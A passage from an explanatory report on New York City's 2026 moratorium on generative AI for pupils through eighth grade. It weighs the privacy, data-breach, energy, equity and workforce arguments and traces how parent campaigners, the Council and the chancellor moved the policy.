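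Amira also tells families that it never stores recordings with a child's identity attached. But it promises to delete a particular child's data when the school asks, so presumably it can match a recording to a child for as long as it keeps the recording. The petition's complaint that parents had "no means of knowing" how the company used their children's voices was therefore fair, even if the company's practices were better than many parents feared.

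Some campaigners may also have worried that a company like OpenAI would get the recordings. Amira denies sharing pupils' data with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists Amira as a customer in *Amira helps millions of students master reading* and describes spoken conversations with elementary pupils about what they have read. Both companies can be right if Amira uses Claude to prepare material in advance, which would fit Amira's promise that a person has approved every response a child hears.

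A program without AI that recorded children reading would raise the same questions about storage and access. AI gives the company an extra reason to want the recordings, because they are good training material for software that has to understand small children. It also makes mistakes harder to undo, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Is a voice recording biometric data?

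The petition calls the recordings "sensitive biometric data". Regulation A-820 defines a biometric record as a record of a characteristic "that can be used for automated recognition of an individual", and gives voiceprints as an example. A voiceprint is a mathematical description of a voice that lets a computer recognize the speaker. Amira says it never makes one. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but somebody could make a voiceprint from it, so the coalition has some basis for arguing that a recording "can be used" for automated recognition and therefore meets the definition.

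The coalition had a weaker case when it cited the State Education Department. The petition's signers understood that the department had told schools not to collect biometric data without parents' input. The passage that Haimson quotes in her slides requires schools to consider "parental input" along with privacy, civil rights and whether the tool works, so a school could consider parents' views and go ahead anyway. The guidance was also about technology that identifies people, such as face recognition, and a reading tutor does not identify people. Education Law 2-d mentions biometric information only to stop districts from reporting it to the state.

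The vendor has to protect children's voice recordings whichever label applies to them. Audio files count as records under A-820, and Amira concedes that a voice recording may be identifiable information under federal law. But schools may legally share data without asking each parent if the vendor is doing a job that school employees would otherwise do and the district controls how the vendor uses the data. The campaigners could reasonably want a stricter rule for young children's voices, but the DOE did not need every family's consent under the existing one.

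Officials in New Mexico had similar concerns. *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026), published the day before New York announced its ban, reported that 35 state lawmakers had asked for new safeguards on Amira and that the Las Cruces school district had deleted recordings. The company disputed the lawmakers' concerns.

### The breaches, and whether AI was involved

Besides privacy policies, the campaigners could point to the fact that hackers had repeatedly obtained city students' data. The largest breach, in the 2021–22 school year, was of the online grading platform Illuminate and affected about 820,000 current and former students, according to Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026). Illuminate agreed in November 2025 to pay $5.1 million to New York and two other states. In 2023 hackers took data on about 45,000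 city students by exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program the DOE used.

In December 2024 hackers broke into PowerSchool's student records system, affecting more than 3,000 students and 317 staff members in New York City. They used the login details of a subcontractor's employee, according to *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* (Haimson, 2026). The DOE did not learn of the breach until January 2025. It then had to contact schools one by one to ask whether they used the program, and found that four did.

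None of these three products was an AI product, and the known causes were ordinary ones, such as a stolen login and a software flaw. The breaches that made parents distrust the DOE would have happened without generative AI. State auditors counted 141 data incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, involving both vendors and the DOE's own systems, and some of those may have involved AI.

The same is true of a lawsuit over Naviance, a college advising platform that PowerSchool owns and many city high schools use. According to NYC Public School Parents, the plaintiffs alleged that it sent students' names, photographs and private messages with teachers to Google, Microsoft and another company. PowerSchool agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle the case.

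The coalition's better argument was that a department with this record should not add products that collect more data. An audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, gave that argument strong support in May 2026. The auditors found that the DOE had no complete inventory of the software its schools used and that about a quarter of its employees had skipped the annual privacy training. The DOE had reported nearly half of the incidents to the state after the ten-day deadline and had taken more than 60 days to notify families in about 11 percent of cases. The auditors did not find a direct violation of the federal student privacy law.

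The DOE accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to start tracking which programs each school uses. It blamed the delays on slow investigations by outside companies. But it rejected the finding that it lacked central oversight, because it vets every vendor through its central ERMA review. The auditors replied that the DOE could approve a product and still not know which schools had it or what data was in it, as was the case after the PowerSchool breach.

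Parents cannot find the missing information themselves. The NYC Department of Education posts vendors' answers about their privacy practices, but warns that the page is not a list of approved vendors and that some of the agreements may have expired. BetaNYC (2026) noted that when the AI Working Group asked for the names of AI products, officials cited non-disclosure agreements, even though the city's annual report on algorithms already listed seven of the department's AI tools and their vendors. In June, City Council member Eric Dinowitz introduced bills to require an annual report on approved AI tools and a quarterly report on breaches, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026).

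A moratorium on AI does not fix these problems in conventional software. On October 28, eight weeks after the city announced its ban, the Panel for Educational Policy extended a PowerSchool contract for reporting staff absences. All 13 of Mamdani's appointees voted for the extension, and all five parent-selected members voted against it. In its contract summary, the DOE cited the company's "satisfactory performance" and advised that the breach did "not present any major security concerns". Haimson told the panel that the department had also approved further use of the records system that hackers had broken into.

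### How much electricity and water would pupils' prompts use?

The environmental objection was broader. In the coalition's March statement, Olenick called AI a driver of "climate collapse and global water bankruptcy". The petition from the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy quotes a forecast by MIT researchers that data centers would use as much electricity by 2026 as Japan or Russia. That forecast was too high. According to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), the International Energy Agency put data centers' 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours. That is roughly half of what Japan uses. But the campaigners were right that use is rising, and the agency expects it to double by 2030, mostly because of AI, as Asianet Newsable reported in November.

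It is a separate matter how much of this New York's schools could cause. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Suppose all 900,000 pupils, including the preschoolers, sent ten prompts on each of 180 school days:

900,000 × 10 × 180 = 1.62 billion prompts a year

1.62 billion × 0.24 watt-hours ≈ 389,000 kilowatt-hours a year

That is about what 37 average American homes use. At a deliberately low guess, the city's schools use 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per pupil a year, or 450 million in all. The prompts would add less than a tenth of 1 percent to that. They would also use less electricity than the pupils' devices, since a laptop that draws 10 watts uses as much in 15 minutes as a pupil's ten daily prompts.

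Google has an interest in a low number, and its estimate covers only text and leaves out the energy used in training. Pictures and video can take far more energy, as can newer models that work through a problem at length before answering. Programs that listen to a child read also do a different kind of task. Even if every prompt used ten times as much electricity, the total would still be under 1 percent of the schools' assumed use.

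Google estimated that each prompt uses 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. Over a year that comes to roughly 420,000 liters for the whole school system, or about a pint per pupil. New York City uses that much water in about ten seconds. The estimate covers cooling at the data center but not the water that power plants use, so the true figure is higher. A data center in a dry region can still strain the local supply, but the city's pupils would account for very little of that strain.

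The DOE had not published a calculation like this, and may not have made one. Haimson complained that the department did not even claim in its March guidance to have assessed AI's effect on the environment, and Olenick wanted "concrete answers" instead of "vague platitudes". That criticism is fair, although the answer would probably have helped the department's case.

### The schools as a large customer

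Olenick also objected to the city using its "purchasing power" to support the growth of AI. A big customer's influence on an industry can exceed its share of the industry's electricity use, for example if it sets terms that other districts copy or teaches a million children to treat chatbots as a normal part of schoolwork.

This argument is limited on climate because pupils' prompts use little electricity. If all of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools sent ten text prompts a day, they would use less than 0.01 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2025. Even if every district followed New York and stopped, companies would have almost as much reason to build data centers. The habits that children form could matter more in the long run, but nobody has measured that effect, and children could still use AI on their phones at home during a two-year pause in schools.

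A better argument about privacy is based on the city's purchasing power. A district that makes up a large part of a vendor's business can refuse to sign unless the company stops training on children's voices, deletes recordings by default and publishes the settings it uses. Amira already offers districts some of these choices. New York could have demanded these terms without waiting for a moratorium. It could also demand similar terms for PowerSchool's records system, which schools can keep using during a moratorium.

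## What is the case against a pause?

A moratorium may also harm some children, who could miss out on help or learn to use AI somewhere worse. People who made this argument in 2026 included DOE officials, a former head of Chicago's schools, New York's technology lobby and teachers who used AI. Many of them were thinking of teenagers, so their arguments are stronger against the petition, which covered every grade, than against the city's ban, which stops at eighth grade.

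### Pupils already use it

When the campaigners rallied at City Hall in April, the DOE's press secretary, Nicole Brownstein, told Bamberger that many pupils and teachers were "already engaging with AI in their lives", so schools should teach them to use it safely. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports a similar argument from supporters of AI education, who said that school is the ideal place to learn because teachers can provide support and safeguards.

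Brownstein was right about students' use of AI. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a survey of American students for the research organization RAND. The table combines the findings as K-12 Dive and Education Week (2026) reported them.

| | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for homework, May 2025 | 30% | 49% |
| Used AI for homework, December 2025 | 46% | 63% |
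| Worried that AI harms their critical thinking, February 2025 | 48% | 55% |
| Worried that AI harms their critical thinking, December 2025 | 68% | 65% |
| Said their school permits AI for homework | 9% | 7% |

Heavy use was less common. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help. Ten percent said all or most, 21 percent some, 23 percent a little, and 45 percent none.

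RAND's survey included no students younger than middle schoolers, so it gives no figure for first graders like Garrett's child. The argument that students already use AI is weakest at that age, since some of those children first used AI in school.

The campaigners saw the same habits as a reason for a pause. Syeda Sara, a 14-year-old from a Queens high school, told the April rally that students were using AI "to generate answers instead of learning". The petition compares AI to cellphones, which schools banned even though most teenagers had them, and calls that ban a success that came ten years too late.

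The comparison only partly answers Brownstein's argument, because a chatbot can either explain a problem or do it, depending on what the pupil asks for. Students did better on later tests in several of the experiments that steered them toward using AI to learn. But Brownstein's argument depends on whether a pupil who practices good habits with a teacher will keep to them when working alone that evening, and those tests don't show that.

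The petition would not have stopped schools from teaching about AI, and the City Council members' June letter made an exception for "education on the multiple risks", ArcaMax reported. BetaNYC argues that the city's computer science curriculum already covers much of what pupils need to know. But the September announcement describes AI literacy lessons only for high school. The critics of the city's ban have a good point here, because a seventh grader who uses ChatGPT for homework may get no lesson on it.

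### Who gets help at home

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York City principal who later ran Chicago's schools, heads Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity. He told Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI regardless, but "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer." Kirkland (2026) made race central to the objection in *AI moratorium is not protecting Black children*, an Amsterdam News opinion piece. Even *NYC is right to put a pause on the digital revolution*, a student's argument in The Ticker against the proposed AI high school, conceded that unequal access was "a valid equity concern".

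Poorer teenagers use AI more for schoolwork than richer ones, which suggests that they don't lack access to it. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, 20 percent of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share was similar in households earning up to $75,000, but fell to 7 percent in households earning more. About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with roughly half of white teenagers. Black teenagers were also the most likely to feel highly confident using them.

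These figures undercut what Brizard said about access but suggest a better argument. Poorer teenagers have chatbots, but many may lack a paid tutor or a parent with time to check their homework. If so, the city could guide them at school in using a tool they already rely on.

The campaigners can use the same figures to argue for a pause. If students learn less when they get answers from a chatbot, as they did in Turkey, then the poorer teenagers who rely on chatbots the most probably lose the most. First-generation college students also lost more than others in the large American university trial. Pew's survey is national and starts at age 13, so it provides little evidence about the children the city's ban covers.

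Some wealthy families do pay for AI schooling. Alpha School, a private network with a campus in Lower Manhattan, charges close to $65,000 a year, and its pupils do two hours of academic work a day with AI tutoring software. According to *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026), the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman is both Alpha's best-known promoter and the most visible critic of the pause. If Alpha's software teaches better than ordinary lessons, keeping such software out of public schools would widen the gap between wealthy pupils and the rest.

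There is little reason to assume that it does. Alpha claims that its students rank in the top 1 to 2 percent nationally, but it does not have to report results to the state, and children whose parents can pay that much tend to score well anyway. The news site 404 Media obtained internal documents that showed illogical multiple-choice questions in Alpha's AI-generated lessons.

Alexa Avilés, the City Council member who drafted the June letter with advocates, responded to claims about AI's benefits by saying the technology was "littered with bias and inequities". MORE-UFT made a similar charge about programs that give pupils instant feedback on writing. Neither gave figures on bias in the products city schools use, and the DOE's review did not test for it.

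### Getting ready for work

Brownstein also said that the DOE was preparing pupils for "the workplace of the future", much as Banks had argued when he lifted the short-lived ChatGPT block in 2023. Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, agreed, pointing out in the NYC Mayor's Office release on the ban that New York now has more tech jobs than the San Francisco Bay Area. She was pleased that high school students would have AI tools for career preparation and recommended expanding their access "beyond one hour per week".

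Tech:NYC did not ask the city to drop the ban. Samuels wanted "age-appropriate learning" with AI in the younger grades, but she credited the mayor and the chancellor with listening to all sides and joined the task force that will advise on what comes next. Gioino reports that more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, have signed a letter calling for mandatory computer science and AI education in every American high school. Some of the signers sell AI, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their request concerns high schools, so it is compatible with a ban that ends at eighth grade.

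A child who started sixth grade in September 2026 will finish high school in June 2033, or college in 2037. Even if the city extended its ban on the lower grades every year, she would reach high school in 2029 with four years left to learn to use AI. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so what she learned about using a chatbot at 11 would probably be out of date before her first job.

Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an essay by a veteran education technology researcher, calls lessons on prompting "destined for obsolescence". The researcher has few objections to the ban for the youngest children but finds the rules for older ones too strict. The essay proposes that every junior and senior work intensively with one of the most advanced AI models under a teacher's guidance, even if only to criticize it.

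A child under 14 would therefore lose little in job skills by waiting a year or two. The child might lose some help with schoolwork, but probably not much, judging by the Tennessee trial. Early exposure to the technology might also lead some children to choose computing later, but chatbots are not the only way to provide it. A lack of computer science education is a bigger obstacle to a tech career than a year without AI in sixth grade. More than 80 percent of the city's pupils had received no computer science education in the previous year, and graduates of its public schools held only 8 percent of the city's tech jobs, according to the New York City Council's *Chair Gutierrez and Joseph Lead Hearing on AI*.

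The pause sought in the petition would have hurt older students more than younger ones. Under a two-year halt starting in September 2026, that year's juniors and seniors would have gone on to jobs or college without any supervised practice with AI at school. Kaliris Salas said at the April rally, "There's no rush", which is reasonable for an 11-year-old but much less so for someone graduating in nine months.

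Clancy told Gould that the city's high school pilots were a way to outsource teachers' work to AI. "There's no way that that's getting [students] ready for the future," she said. If she is right that a pilot capped at 45 minutes a week will not prepare anyone for a job, that could equally be a reason to give students more practice.

### Pupils who need AI to follow a lesson

Assembly member Jo Anne Simon, who used to teach deaf students and chaired a dyslexia organization, said at the September press conference that the policy's attention to assistive technology was "so critical" for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. She supported the ban because it had exceptions for these pupils, but the petition exempted neither group.

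Whether AI helps a pupil depends on what the lesson is meant to teach. A child with dyslexia may understand history but be unable to read the textbook, and software that puts a chapter into simpler words lets that child learn the history. In a reading lesson, the same software would do the child's work. Likewise, a pupil who has just arrived from Ecuador can learn about photosynthesis from a translated worksheet, but learns little English by having a chatbot write an English essay. Neither a blanket ban nor a blanket exemption would separate the useful cases from the harmful ones.

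A city moratorium also could not simply remove a tool that a disabled pupil's IEP calls for, because federal law requires schools to provide what is in the plan. According to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, Chancellor Samuels promised individual arrangements for multilingual learners and for some pupils with IEPs or 504 plans, which set out accommodations under a federal disability rights law.

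The campaigners do not seem to have opposed this. In the statement Klein quotes, Clancy criticizes the high school pilots and the unenforced screen-time limits but does not mention exceptions for disabled pupils. Adding a sentence about these exceptions to the petition could have settled the matter.

### Teachers' time

Teachers who like AI often say it saves them work. Natalia Babushkina, the Brooklyn math teacher, uses it to plan lessons and add steps that help students through a task, according to the UFT.

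In the NPR poll, a minority of the teachers who had used AI for work said it saved them three hours or more a week. That adds up to at least 108 hours over a 36-week school year, or more than two full working weeks. Teachers estimated these savings themselves. Ipsos did not time their work, and the estimates may leave out time spent correcting the AI's output.

Teachers stood to lose little of this time under the city's ban, which lets them keep planning lessons with AI. The title of *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts their access with the ban for students. The petition was stricter but apparently would still have let teachers use AI for some purposes.

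MORE denied that AI was the solution to teachers' workload, and the petition suggested spending software money on smaller classes, among other things. Smaller classes would help teachers, but the savings may not pay for many. If the city saved $10 million a year on AI contracts and a teacher cost $125,000 a year with benefits, it could hire 80 teachers, or one for every 20 schools. Shrinking classes across the system would take far more money.

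Some people associated with MORE were open to AI training. In MORE-UFT's *An open letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, two union chapter leaders complained that ordinary members had little say in the academy's launch, but thought the academy could promote "robust dialogue" about the technology. They wanted it to do more than teach people to use the tools "unquestioningly".

### What evidence could settle

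Researchers could resolve several of these disputes by testing whether supervised practice changes how pupils use AI for homework, whether poorer children gain or lose more than others, and how many hours teachers really save. Vital City proposes comparing classes that use Quill, one of the high school pilot tools, with similar classes that do not. It also suggests comparing students' work on the same assignment before and after the pilot.

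Other disagreements are about what school is for, and they would remain even if all of those questions had good answers. If a trial showed that an AI tutor taught fractions as well as a teacher, Tech:NYC might see a reason to expand its use. Mamdani might still object, because he believes children need human connection to learn and should find out "what it feels like to not know the answer". The researcher in Vital City wants students to study the power and politics of AI as part of becoming citizens.

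They can also disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. In March the DOE thought waiting was the greater risk, but by September it had decided that young children should wait. Vital City argues that the science had not changed in between. That overlooks the Tennessee trial, which came out in August, but the trial found a small gain in math scores, which gave the DOE little reason to ban AI.

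## How did the demand become city policy between April and August 2026?

In mid-April the campaigners had little reason to expect a ban. The DOE was halfway through the 45-day comment period on its March guidance and planned to publish a final version in June. Mamdani had given no sign that he disagreed with his chancellor. When Bamberger asked for the mayor's view, a spokesperson referred the question to the DOE.

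### The April rally and the national letter

The AIM Coalition rallied in City Hall Park on April 16. Brad Lander, a former city comptroller whom Mamdani had endorsed for Congress, spoke at the rally. He compared letting AI do schoolwork to "sending a robot to the gym", Touré reported. In 2024 the city halted the expansion of an AI reading program after Lander called for citywide rules, according to Chalkbeat's *Manhattan proposal for NYC’s first AI-focused public high school sparks pushback* (2026).

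Clancy told the crowd that Mamdani had said in an interview he did not use AI. Alma, an eight-year-old from Brooklyn, asked why, then, he was trying to make her and her friends use it. She and Syeda Sara, the ninth grader from Queens, then handed the petition to Ailish Brady, a senior education adviser at City Hall, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026).

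They also handed her a letter that Fairplay, the group that opposes marketing to children, had published that day. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asked for a nationwide five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI, from preschool through high school. The coalition's press release wrongly credited the letter to 260 organizations. The signers were 120 organizations and 142 individual experts, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026).

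Haimson called the timing serendipitous in Class Size Matters' *News from our anti-AI rally* (2026). But the coalition's release includes a statement from Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, so the two groups were working together by that day.

The Fairplay signers overstated the research on one point. They wrote that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests than students who don't, even when developers have told the chatbot not to give answers. In the Turkish experiment, students who used the hint-giving tutor did not do worse. The letter still helped the New York campaigners because it made a two-year moratorium in one city look moderate.

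### The AI high school

The city's first concrete retreat was over Next Generation Technology High School, which the DOE wanted to open in the financial district in September 2026. The school would have started with about 100 ninth graders and grown to about 450 students, who would have studied AI, computer science, robotics, cybersecurity and advanced math. It was to be "screened", meaning it would choose students by their academic records.

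Gary Beidleman, the superintendent of Manhattan's high schools, presented the idea for the school to a parent council on February 25. He said it grew out of a Google fellowship he held in 2024, and that Google and OpenAI were on the planning team. Officials first promoted it as an "AI school", then said students would learn about AI, not be taught by it. By mid-March the school had held three online open houses, and its interest form stated that it was "set to open", although the Panel for Educational Policy had not voted on it, Chalkbeat reported.

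The school had some supporters. Beidleman wanted students to be "creators, not consumers, of technology". The Citywide Council on High Schools backed the plan, as did Naveed Hasan, the panel member who knew most about technology. Samuels said many eighth graders had applied. But a petition in favor, started by the school's founding principal, had fewer than 100 signatures that March.

Many of the opponents objected mainly for reasons other than AI. Lower Manhattan Community School, a middle school in the same building, had wanted for years to add high school grades, and its families expected Next Generation to take the space. Greg Faulkner, the panel's chair, objected to the screening, which he said kept the city's schools segregated. Other parents did not want an AI school before the city had AI rules.

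The plan was also linked to other unpopular proposals. Next Generation would have replaced the Urban Assembly School of Business for Young Women, a school of only 91 students that the DOE wanted to close. The panel was due to vote on both the opening and the closure on April 29, along with three proposals for the Upper West Side. Two of those would have ended the middle grades at P.S. 191 and the Manhattan School for Children, and the third would have moved the Center School to another building. City officials wanted to address falling enrollment and make room for smaller classes. Samuels had worked on these three plans in his previous job as the local superintendent. The Center School's families and students collected more signatures against the move than the citywide AI petition had at the time, with a total of more than 3,000 according to West Side Spirit's *Dept. of Education Backpedals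 on UWS Closures After Backlash*.

On April 27, two days before the vote, Samuels withdrew Next Generation and the three Upper West Side proposals. He told Chalkbeat (2026) that families wanted more time and that he wanted to finish the AI guidance before proposing such a school. The panel still approved closing the business school, according to the New York City Department of Education's *School Utilization Proposals* (2026).

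Samuels denied that he had been afraid of losing the vote, but he probably would have lost it. According to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, Faulkner had written to ask him to withdraw the school, and said he did not believe a single member would have voted for it. The AI campaigners could fairly count this as a win, but they shared it with the middle school's families and the critics of selective admissions.

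### Seven hours of testimony

Despite the withdrawal, more than 100 New Yorkers testified over nearly seven hours at the April 29 meeting, most of them against any AI in the classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. A mother from Park Slope, who brought two toddlers and said she had never been an activist before, complained that the city would not tell her which applications her children were using. Students objected to a digital hall pass that 150 schools used to track bathroom trips, a privacy complaint that is not necessarily about AI.

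Julia Nasef, a student member of the panel, took a milder view. She said many of her classmates found AI helpful when they used it "intentionally" to understand math and science, and she asked for clear guidelines.

The panel had 30 contracts to vote on, three of them for educational technology. It rejected only the one with Age of Learning, the early childhood company. It approved $500,000 for the digital products of Kaplan, a test preparation company that had recently added AI features, even though speakers pointed out that a data breach at Kaplan had exposed the personal information of 1.4 million people. The results may have differed because Age of Learning's program was for very young children, while Kaplan's AI was an addition to products for a wide range of grades.

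The night's testimony therefore did not stop the DOE from buying software with AI in it. But Hasan, who had supported the AI high school, announced that night that he now wanted a two-year moratorium so that the city could work on data privacy and concerns about learning. Faulkner was not ready to support one. He told Chalkbeat that a moratorium worried him, but that he did not know enough about the technology and nobody had briefed the panel on the research.

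### "We missed the mark"

In a March statement published by the New York City Department of Education (2026), Samuels called AI "a powerful tool" for making teachers more efficient. He was more critical when he spoke at Bank Street College of Education in Manhattan on May 26. "We missed the mark," he said of the guidance, according to *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) by Chalkbeat, which obtained a partial recording. He called AI the most invasive technology that schools had seen.

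He said he had first thought that AI was here and schools had to figure it out, and had assumed that families were afraid of it. As he listened to them, he came to think they were angry because they did not trust public institutions, the city's data security or the technology companies. Better explanations may calm people who are afraid of a tool, but they are less likely to work on people who distrust whoever is explaining it.

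By then the DOE had the public's comments. A DOE official told a parent meeting that more than 6,000 had arrived by the May 8 deadline, 48 percent from educators and 42 percent from parents. Those percentages don't show what the commenters wanted. The coalition had urged its supporters to ask for a moratorium, so some of the comments presumably came from its campaign.

Samuels shared the stage with Shael Polakow-Suransky, the college's president and a former deputy chancellor, who described a Bronx class using an AI tutor to convert fractions to decimals. Many students eventually got the right answers, but few seemed to understand what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help. Dan Weisberg, another former deputy chancellor, had recently argued in favor of AI, saying it could help teachers identify students who were far behind and plan lessons for them.

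Samuels promised little that evening, saying the DOE was "looking very closely" at restricting AI for the youngest children, particularly those aged three to five. The next day Randi Weingarten, the head of the national teachers' union, went further than the chancellor and proposed keeping student-facing AI out of elementary schools altogether.

### The Council's letter and hearing

On June 9 the coalition rallied outside City Hall again, this time with the actress Ilana Glazer. The same day, 29 of the 51 City Council members sent Mamdani and Samuels a letter asking them to "immediately pause" the use of generative AI in schools. Councilwoman Alexa Avilés of Brooklyn had drafted it with advocates.

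The signers ranged politically from Avilés and Shahana Hanif, who belong to the Democratic Socialists of America, to conservative Democrats and Joann Ariola, a Queens Republican, according to Bamberger in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*. The majority leader, Shaun Abreu, and the chair of the technology committee, Carmen De La Rosa, signed, but Eric Dinowitz, who chairs the education committee, did not.

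The Council members wanted the pause to last until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails" with public and expert input, rather than for a fixed two years. They were also annoyed that the DOE seemed to be pressing ahead while it reviewed the comments. They wrote that officials had put dozens of new AI products on the department's portal for teachers in the previous few weeks.

The letter had no legal force. Twenty-nine votes are enough to pass a bill in the Council but five short of overriding a mayor's veto. But the Council could hold a hearing, and it scheduled one for June 24.

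Two days before the hearing, the coalition published another letter, from nearly 500 artists, writers and actors, including the photographer Nan Goldin. They argued that AI would dampen children's creativity and objected that companies had trained it on artists' work without consent. Clancy told Farfan (2026), in *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools*, that the coalition had timed the letter for the last week of school because it wanted the mayor to act before summer.

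The Department of Education told the City Council in June that the final guidance would be late. Officials partly attributed the delay to a "shifting national conversation" that had escalated in the previous couple of weeks, Chalkbeat reported. They now planned to publish the guidance before the new school year and were considering stricter limits, especially for young children. The number of comments had reached about 6,500.

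Department officials also struggled at the hearing to say how many schools were using products with AI, or which ones, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*. On June 30 Dinowitz formally introduced his bill for annual reports, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026). It would also require the DOE to publish how it approves AI tools and whether students may use them.

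### The purchasing pause

In July Samuels emailed principals asking them to stop buying educational software until the guidance was final. Chalkbeat called this the most concrete step officials had yet taken. The request covered all kinds of educational software, which made it broader than the campaigners' demand, but it was much narrower in that schools could keep using what they already had. The DOE also surveyed schools about which programs they used.

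Samuels exempted software that schools needed to provide legally required services or to open in September. Principals were still worried. Many schools take attendance and record grades with commercial programs, and they often have to submit a new purchase order each year even for software they have long used. One Manhattan principal complained that schools had already set their budgets and planned their extra help for struggling students. A pause in April would have caused less trouble. The DOE's slowness was more responsible for this than the campaign, which had been asking for a decision since before the budgets existed.

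### What Mamdani said, and when

Before the Democratic primary in June 2025, Mamdani criticized Adams's approach to AI in the NYC Kids PAC survey. That summer he told business leaders that AI could be useful for preparing lesson plans, then partly retreated, saying it should supplement teachers, not replace them, Touré reported. He may have made the first remark on July 16, when he took questions from about 150 technology and business leaders. The group discussed how AI could make city government more efficient, according to Partnership for New York City's *Statement on July 16 Meeting with Zohran Mamdani* (2025).

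Schools were not a large part of Mamdani's campaign. His website had one 168-word paragraph about them, according to Chalkbeat's *How would Mamdani improve NYC public schools?* (2025). But on the first day of school that September, he stood in Queens with the president of the teachers' union and enthusiastically supported the state's new school cellphone ban.

As mayor, Mamdani seems to have left AI to Samuels through the spring. After the April rally, Haimson complained that he was paying little attention to K-12 students and had no education adviser of his own, since Brady worked for his deputy. At the September press conference, a reporter asked how directly he had been involved in the move from the March guidance to a ban. According to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, Mamdani credited Samuels with leading the process and did not describe any role of his own. He said the city had always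 meant the March announcement to start a conversation.

His position changed less than the headlines might suggest. His remarks in 2025 were about teachers, and the September policy still lets teachers plan lessons with AI. He had said little in public about pupils' use of chatbots before he announced that the youngest two-thirds of pupils could not use them.

### Why the city changed its mind

The best evidence that the campaign influenced city policy comes from Samuels. In May he admitted a mistake and said he saw the issue differently because of families' reaction. Councilwoman Rita Joseph told parents in September, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," but this is weaker evidence, since politicians like to be seen listening. BetaNYC, a civic technology group, concluded that "parents forced this." Its director served on Mamdani's transition team, which might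 have inclined the group to give the mayor more of the credit, but it credited the parents.

The campaign probably influenced him mostly by appearing repeatedly in places where officials had to respond, such as the comment period, the panel's meetings and the Council. The petition alone was probably not enough, since it still had only about 3,000 signatures when he spoke.

The Council is hard to treat as a separate cause because advocates helped write its letter. The letter also can't explain why Samuels conceded the main point, since he did so two weeks before the Council members signed it. Their pressure more plausibly affected what came next. The DOE announced its delay to the Council, and it paused purchases and surveyed schools only after officials had been unable to answer the Council's questions.

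There is also good evidence that the wider reaction against screens and phones contributed to the policy. DOE officials themselves cited the national conversation. Mamdani announced limits on screen time together with the AI moratorium, and thanked Governor Kathy Hochul for helping to pave the way with the phone ban. State Senator Jabari Brisport said that lawmakers had waited for more than a decade of research before they banned phones, and was glad the city was not waiting that long to act on AI. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium at almost the same time, as Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, and a coalition of New York parents can hardly have been the main reason for that. New York might have restricted AI for young children eventually without the AIM Coalition, though probably later.

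The evidence that mayoral politics influenced the policy is more circumstantial. In April, Mamdani was asking state lawmakers for four more years of control over the schools, partly by promising to listen to parents. Chalkbeat pointed out that losing a prominent vote at the panel could have made that harder to get, which would help explain why Samuels withdrew the four proposals when he did. It explains September much less well, because lawmakers had settled the matter in May by giving Mamdani two years. He still had to keep his allies happy, including the democratic socialists and the education groups that had supported him, and the coalition kept quoting his campaign promise to consult parents. But there is no public evidence that he ordered Samuels to change course.

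BetaNYC also suggested that a Manhattan congressional primary in June gave any administration a reason to delay, but it offered no evidence linking the race to the schools. Outside groups spent more than $21 million on the primary, largely in a fight over whether states may regulate AI. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law, lost.

None of these explanations accounts for the decision to stop at eighth grade. In May Samuels was talking about children aged three to five. Weingarten's proposal covered elementary schools, and the state union wanted a complete ban only for the youngest pupils. The coalition and Fairplay wanted to include high schools. In late June the DOE was still talking only about stricter limits for young students, so officials probably settled on eighth grade in July or August, after the public comment period and the Council hearing.

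## What did the city ban in September, and how does that compare with the demand?

Mamdani and Samuels announced the new policy at the Brooklyn STEAM Center on the morning of September 2, eight days before the school year began. The DOE posted a written version that evening. The two versions mostly agree, but City Hall made parts of the policy sound stricter than they are in the DOE's text and announced one ban that the text leaves out.

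### What changed at each age

New York City Public Schools says schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K through eighth grade in the 2026–27 school year. The department justified the ban by saying the technology can interfere with the human interaction and hands-on learning that young children need.

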